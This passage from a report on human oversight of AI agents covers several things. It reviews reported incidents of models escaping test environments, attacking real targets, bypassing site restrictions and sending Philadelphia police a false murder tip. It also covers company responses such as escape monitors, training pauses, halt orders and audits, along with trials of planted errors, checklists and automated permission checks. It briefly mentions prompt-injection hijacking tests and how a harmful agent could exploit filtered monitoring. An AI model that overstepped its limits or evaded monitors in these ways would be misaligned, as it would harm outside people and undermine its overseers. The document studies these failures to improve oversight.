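Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. It said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. If the incidents were operational failures, fixing the connection would deal with them, but a reckless model also needs supervision in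 environments that people have set up correctly.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models and had published descriptions of them. Vaughan's account of the space shuttle begins similarly, with engineers documenting a fault while flights continue. The resemblance alone doesn't show normalisation of deviance at Anthropic. To establish that, an investigator would need the records of release decisions, to see whether managers had loosened a standard each time a model misbehaved without serious consequences.

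Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff found several other faults in the setup of test environments, which models had used without compromising any outside system. High-reliability organisations treat such near misses as warnings.

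### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A model that does this on enough live pages is likely to reach a form that matters to somebody, so the exercise's designers could have foreseen the general problem, even if they could not have predicted this case.

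CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found it among the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, so the website's filtering had prevented harm long before Anthropic reported the tip.

The police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, 2026). Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

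The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Most involved a model that couldn't complete its task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases affected websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, and that it notified each agency involved. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

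Cutting off internet access protects outsiders without relying on anyone to stay alert. But it makes the tests less realistic, and the company will still have to supervise models that customers use on the live web.

It took days to discover the problem with the GPT-4o update and months to discover the false tip. Huge numbers of people use ChatGPT, and many complain when it changes. An internal test has no customers to complain, so if staff don't read the records and the affected organisation doesn't notice anything odd, nobody else is likely to report the problem.

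### A reviewer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published its own incident report in August 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had connected the exercise to the internet deliberately, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

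The AISI report also describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful change. The refusal worked because the change needed approval before it could take effect. Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts could likewise have refused a dangerous command, but they approved it. One refusal doesn't show how often AISI's reviewers catch harmful changes, since they may have accepted others.

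### Pauses, halt orders and required reviews

OpenAI has twice stopped part of its work because of such risks. In August 2026 it paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

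The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company ordered it after a research model gained limited internet access. The August measures had evidently not prevented this, though some may not have been in place yet.

Stopping work costs money, so a pause is better evidence than a written policy that managers take a risk seriously. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these pauses cost OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Slower training might have freed some capacity for customers.

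OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the controls now in force. The most advanced training runs have no live internet access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

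The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. Before that, a person or a monitor has to notice the problem, and somebody with authority has to decide that it justifies stopping expensive work. Anthropic took up to 81 days to notice the false police tip and tell the police, and no halt order could have made up for that delay. The automatic stop removes the human delay for one kind of problem, if the monitoring works.

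The new reviews could also repeat the failure of the GPT-4o launch, which went ahead after a review. OpenAI wants developers to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

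A safety case based on tests of a model can overlook the people meant to supervise it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers couldn't establish which teams would use the model, what for, or who would oversee it. They also warned that staff who rely too much on AI could let the company's safeguards weaken, and that a later model might exploit this. Tests of the current model can't rule that out, so a safety case would need evidence about the organisation, such as how often its engineers catch errors in code the model writes.

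### Whether employees can speak up

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

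These doubts don't prove that the models are dangerous, and "many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 50%. But the GPT-4o testers had weaker grounds for their doubts, and they were right. Before every release, each company could run an anonymous survey asking its safety staff whether they would approve it, and publish the percentage who said yes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for going to a regulator. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update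 the people who use it on their reports. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of that Act.

The Californian law leaves gaps. A tester who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off would have struggled to show a specific danger of catastrophe. An engineer outside the safety team might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but releasing a model may be legal even if colleagues consider it reckless.

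Little public evidence shows whether employees use these protections. The Californian law requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of employees' reports every year from 2027. But a low total could mean that staff have few concerns, that managers deal with concerns internally, or that staff are afraid to report them.

The visible cases mostly involve people who have left or who talk to journalists. Siddiqui reports that resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers came before OpenAI's discussion of a further pause in September. Leaving hasn't always made it safe to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

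Companies write little about ignored warnings in their reports. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions that the company had "failed to fully answer" about the July incidents. One is whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that it was at risk of such an incident. Public inquiries into the Tempe crash, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal each found that someone inside had given a warning, but those investigators could obtain documents that the organisations would have preferred to keep private.

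### What outside auditors could add

A company's account is most believable where it admits something embarrassing, as OpenAI did about its testers and Anthropic did about its first search. Published incident totals are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company can look better by searching less carefully. For example, a developer that has 20 incidents, finds 16 and publishes them all will look worse than one that has 50 and finds five.

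Outsiders who work only from published documents can't correct for this. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company. They found gaps in the argument, but they couldn't find out what staff had said before the release.

METR has much better access to Anthropic. Under an agreement about the four incidents, it can read transcripts from outside the period in which they happened and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

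More companies may soon have to open their records. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

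The AI companies will also hire their own auditors. Their commitments are voluntary, and even under New York's hiring law, some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. An auditor who can confirm only that a safety team exists and meets would add another of the formal checks that Power criticised.

An auditor with full access could learn much more. She could compare the date of each incident with the dates when staff noticed it, told a manager and informed the people affected. She could interview the testers who advised against a release, count how often managers overruled them, and find out what happened next. She could also plant a fake transcript of a model attacking a real company among the millions of genuine ones, then time how long the developer takes to find it.

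## Trials of ways to improve oversight

An employer who wants better oversight can change what reviewers see when they decide, what they have to answer for, how their work is measured, or the job itself. Researchers have tested the first two changes in short experiments, and airports have long used planted errors to measure security officers. Most ideas for redesigning the job come from aviation, medicine and industry, and few people have tried them in AI oversight.

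### Making people think before they accept advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 adults in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a healthier substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

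| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. It also made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and accuracy on those rose by 19 percentage points, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, so participants probably did about five points worse when the AI was right.

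On these rough figures, cognitive forcing would do more harm with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the two effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. A hospital might still accept that loss if following wrong advice could kill a patient and ignoring right advice would only cause a delay.

People also tend to dislike designs that make them think. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice about a meal was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from forcing, yet they preferred to see the advice immediately. A company that chooses designs by asking users what they like would probably drop cognitive forcing. Forcing also takes time. For someone handling 400 requests a day, a 30-second wait on each would add up to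 three hours and 20 minutes.

Later evidence is mixed. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation made no overall difference. A more promising approach is to warn people about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases. All of the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these. A randomly chosen group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

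According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour of the light would depend on the average confidence rating that three other AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the recommendation. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same group, errors in three of six recommendations had lowered scores by 11.6 points. If the errors in the new trial were equally harmful, the warnings offset about two-thirds of that loss. But the share could be as small as an eighth at the low end of the interval, and the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

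The physicians saw both kinds of warning, so the trial can't show which one helped. The score also covers all six cases, including those with good advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught the bad advice. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect errors that a researcher has inserted more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all three models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, the light would turn green and give the physician another reason to accept it.

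### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether students using an unreliable automated aid in a flight simulation made fewer errors when they expected to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding students accountable for narrower goals, such as fast responses, did not have the same benefit. Judging reviewers by the number of cases they finish each hour is therefore unlikely to reduce automation bias.

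*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also found that accountability helped. In the experiment, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with a decision aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

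Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for their mistakes, which would leave an experimenter little to add. Careful people may also be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a manager couldn't get the same result by telling everyone that they are responsible.

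Adding a second person doesn't reliably improve oversight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

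Accountability can also push people towards the AI's recommendation, as it did with judges who were about to face re-election. If a reviewer has to explain only her overrides, approving everything will be less work. An employer could instead ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including approvals, so that she wouldn't know which ones she would have to defend. Ten explanations a week at three minutes each would take half an hour.

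### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An employer can hold reviewers to account for accuracy only if somebody measures it. Airports measure it with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system also gives security officers feedback and makes threats less rare, which helps because people tend to miss rare targets. At many airports, officers who catch too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

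A company could do something similar with an AI agent's requests. Suppose it plants 200 harmful requests and its reviewers stop 150, a catch rate of 75%. The reviewers might have done slightly better or worse with another 200 requests, so the company needs a margin of error. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

or about 69% to 81%. If each reviewer sees 400 requests a day and the company plants four of them, a team of ten will see 200 plants in a week. Each person will have seen only 20, though. A reviewer who stops 15 of those also has a catch rate of 75%, but her interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The company can quickly find out whether the team has a problem, but it will take much longer to find out who needs help.

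Planted test items are a less reliable measure of reviewers' performance if reviewers can recognise them as plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate the realism of 600 images with projected threats. The officers judged that 34% looked unnatural or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

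Suppose that 34% of the company's plants, or 68 of the 200, are equally easy to recognise, and that reviewers stop all 68 because they look fake. The reviewers then stopped only 82 of the other 132, or 62%. That is well below the interval of 69% to 81%, because the formula allows for chance but not for unrealistic plants. Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of projected threats, but they may have caught some of them by recognising them as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that officers may start looking for signs of a fake rather than for weapons.

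A reviewer could recognise a planted command if it named a folder that the project doesn't contain, or if it arrived at the same time every Monday. To avoid this, the company could copy real harmful requests from past incidents and change the details to suit the current task. It would also have to make sure that approving a planted command doesn't run it.

How hard planted errors are to spot matters as much as how realistic they are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A company could therefore nearly double its reported catch rate by planting larger errors, even if its reviewers got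 no better.

US airports have also had trouble running their tests. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some airports hadn't sent the results of their projected-image tests to a national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. According to GAO, the Transportation Security Administration found faults in its own process for covert checkpoint tests in 2015, and separate covert tests in 2017 revealed weaknesses in officers' performance. A company that relies on planted errors should occasionally have someone else test its reviewers by another method, such as staging a whole task in which an agent gradually exceeds its instructions.

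Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors, among other measures, for overseeing AI agents. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge their performance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better. Reviewers who could lose their job over a missed error have a strong reason to tell colleagues what the planted errors look like.

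### Fewer approvals and better working conditions

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 possible remedies, drawn mostly from research on automation and human attention. Some apply at the moment of decision, such as recording one's own view first. Others change how many decisions people make, how long they work, what skills they practise and whether they benefit from saying yes. Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several remedies, but they don't test them.

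Asking for fewer and more consequential approvals has the best indirect support. Doctors were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more of them, and Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops don't show whether people would catch more errors that way.

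Suppose software sorts an AI agent's 400 daily requests and sends a reviewer only the 40 riskiest, which include 80% of the harmful ones. If she reads each for 30 seconds and catches 60% of the harmful requests she sees, she will stop 48% of all harmful requests in 20 minutes a day. The testers in Anthropic's trial, who saw every prompt, stopped 13.6%. At the same 60% catch rate, she would stop a larger share than they did as long as the software sent her at least 23% of the harmful requests. This assumes she reads all 40 requests, which is easier to expect than reading all 400.

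Four other proposals would change the working conditions of reviewers.

| Proposal | How it might help | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time and breaks | Reviewers are less tired and rushed | Each person reviews fewer cases |
| Rotation between tasks | Nobody has to watch an AI system all day | Knowledge gets lost at each handover |
| Practice without AI | People keep the skills they need to judge its output | The work is slower |
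| Separating reviewers from those who benefit | Reviewers gain nothing by saying yes | They know less about the task |

No published trials seem to have tested whether any of these changes helps people overseeing AI catch more errors. The extra time they take is easier to estimate. If a case takes four minutes by hand and two minutes with AI, doing one case in ten by hand would increase total working time by 10%. A company could test whether this is worthwhile by randomly assigning half of its teams to do it, then comparing how many of the same planted errors each team catches six months later.

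Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary is particularly difficult with AI agents. The programmer who reviews an agent's command is usually the person who needs the task done, so refusing delays their own work. A colleague with no stake in the deadline might be more willing to refuse, but may not know why the agent needs the command. For most commands, finding a colleague would also take longer than running them by hand. Separation makes more sense for a few serious decisions, such as whether to change a live database.

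### Reporting mistakes without fear

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that a company thinks to plant. Reviewers may know of other mistakes, but they have little reason to admit that they approved something harmful. One possible solution is confidential reporting, which is already used in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

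An AI company would find it harder to promise confidentiality, because its software already records who approved each action. Someone who reports approving a dangerous command at 3:40 pm on Tuesday is easy to identify. The company could have an outside body receive the reports, as NASA does for the aviation regulator, and promise not to search its logs for the person responsible. Reviewers would have to believe that promise, and they might stop reporting if even one of them were punished.

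Confidential reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since a rise in reports may mean only that reviewers have become more willing to speak. Aviation has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and navigation also contributed, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much confidential reporting helped. The value of confidential reporting for AI oversight remains untested.

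### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgical checklists show what can happen when an apparently successful practice becomes routine across a health system. Before an operation, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and any allergies. They confirm others, such as the instrument and sponge count, before the patient leaves the room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison at 101 hospitals, using the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

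| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, each in a different country | 101 in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 9% lower with the checklist, with a 95% interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. This range is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as in the first study, where deaths fell by nearly half.

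Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in hospitals that had agreed to take part. A local team at each hospital introduced it, trained staff and told them where they were falling short. Even then, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose only from 34% to 57%. Most Ontario hospitals adopted checklists around the time the province began requiring them to report publicly how often they used one. They reported using it in nearly every operation.

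A hospital could report that a team had completed the checklist even if the team never stopped to discuss it. A nurse could have ticked the boxes alone while the surgeon was washing. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed because teams weren't really using it. If so, the required reports measured only the paperwork, much as audits do in Power's account.

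But the first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed, and staff may have worked more carefully because researchers were watching. Some of the hospitals were in poorer countries and had more room to improve than those in Ontario. To learn which explanation matters most, someone would have to observe operations in Ontario and compare outcomes when teams used the checklist properly and when they only ticked the boxes.

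A company that requires reviewers to complete a checklist for each AI output could get the same result as Ontario. If the form asks "Did you check the evidence?", reviewers can answer yes without checking. A better form would ask a question they can answer only by looking at the evidence, such as which laboratory result best supports the AI's diagnosis. Reviewers could still ask a chatbot for the answer, so the company would need to plant errors to find out whether the form helps. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

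### The dispute over routine approvals

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by making its automated check the default in Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build systems that help people exercise judgement, and they give this the same priority as making agents more capable.

Anthropic's best argument is its trial, in which the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers stopped 13.6%. Unlike the testers, the check did as well late in a session as early on. On these figures, an employer who keeps manual approval because a human decision seems safer would let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the check would.

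Outside tests also support the check, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to write attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the check's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude models by hiding malicious instructions in material the models read. None of the attempts succeeded with the check on. But without the check, only about 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, or fewer than one in 720, so this test couldn't show that the check added much.

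Mitchell and colleagues' best argument is that people will still have to make the hardest decisions, and will be less prepared for them if a machine makes all the others. In Claude Code, for example, if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may have spent hours on other work and must now judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the check flags as dangerous. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which works only if they still know how.

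Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could affect future models, because developers use people's reactions to train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. This feedback loop is plausible but still a hypothesis. Replacing the user with an automated check wouldn't necessarily break it, because a model could learn what the check tends to let through.

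Handing review to AI can also leave people with very little to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so even careful readers will miss an important transcript if the filter discards it. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, worry that an AI agent with harmful aims could exploit this arrangement and pass its flaws on to the models it helps build.

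For routine commands shown in ordinary prompts, the evidence clearly favours the automated check. Keeping those prompts wouldn't do much for people's skills, because someone who clicks "yes" without reading isn't practising anything. But Anthropic compared its check with people using the existing prompts, not with people who had fewer decisions, better information and regular practice. Participants in Yan's trial stopped about 60% of the actions that went too far. Their task was easier, but the result suggests that people can do better than the testers' 13.6%.

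### Combining automated checks with human judgement

The two positions overlap more than they appear to. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list include automated checks for matters that don't need human judgement and clear limits on what an agent may do without approval. A company could let software handle routine commands and ask people about decisions where they know something the software doesn't, such as whether a plan fits the project's purpose or whether it is safe to change a live system now.

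The company could also use some of the time it saves to keep people in practice. A programmer who no longer spends 13 minutes a day glancing at 400 requests could use that time to read 26 of the agent's actions properly, or about 5,700 in a year of 220 working days. If one request in 2,000 is harmful and the check stops 89% of those, she could expect to find a harmful one about once every three years. Random sampling alone would give her almost no practice at recognising harm, and she would learn not to expect any. Planting one error a week would give her about 45 a year to find and let the company measure what share she catches.

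The same planted errors can test the automated check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information that the papers should have contained. A company that found the same weakness in its own check could add a second check from another developer and ask people to look for missing steps, such as a backup that the agent should have made before deleting a folder.

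Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the combined systems may also have objected to many correct passages. If several checks together flag a tenth of an agent's 400 daily requests, the reviewer will have 40 to read. If they flag half, she will have 200 and may soon go back to approving them without reading. Before adding a check, the company would need to know how many more harmful actions the check catches for each additional harmless one it sends to a person.

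To settle the dispute, a company could randomly assign programmers to use the check alone or with a few well-explained decisions and regular practice. Both groups would receive the same planted errors during normal work. After six months, the company could give both groups a task in a test environment with the check switched off and see who notices when the agent goes wrong.
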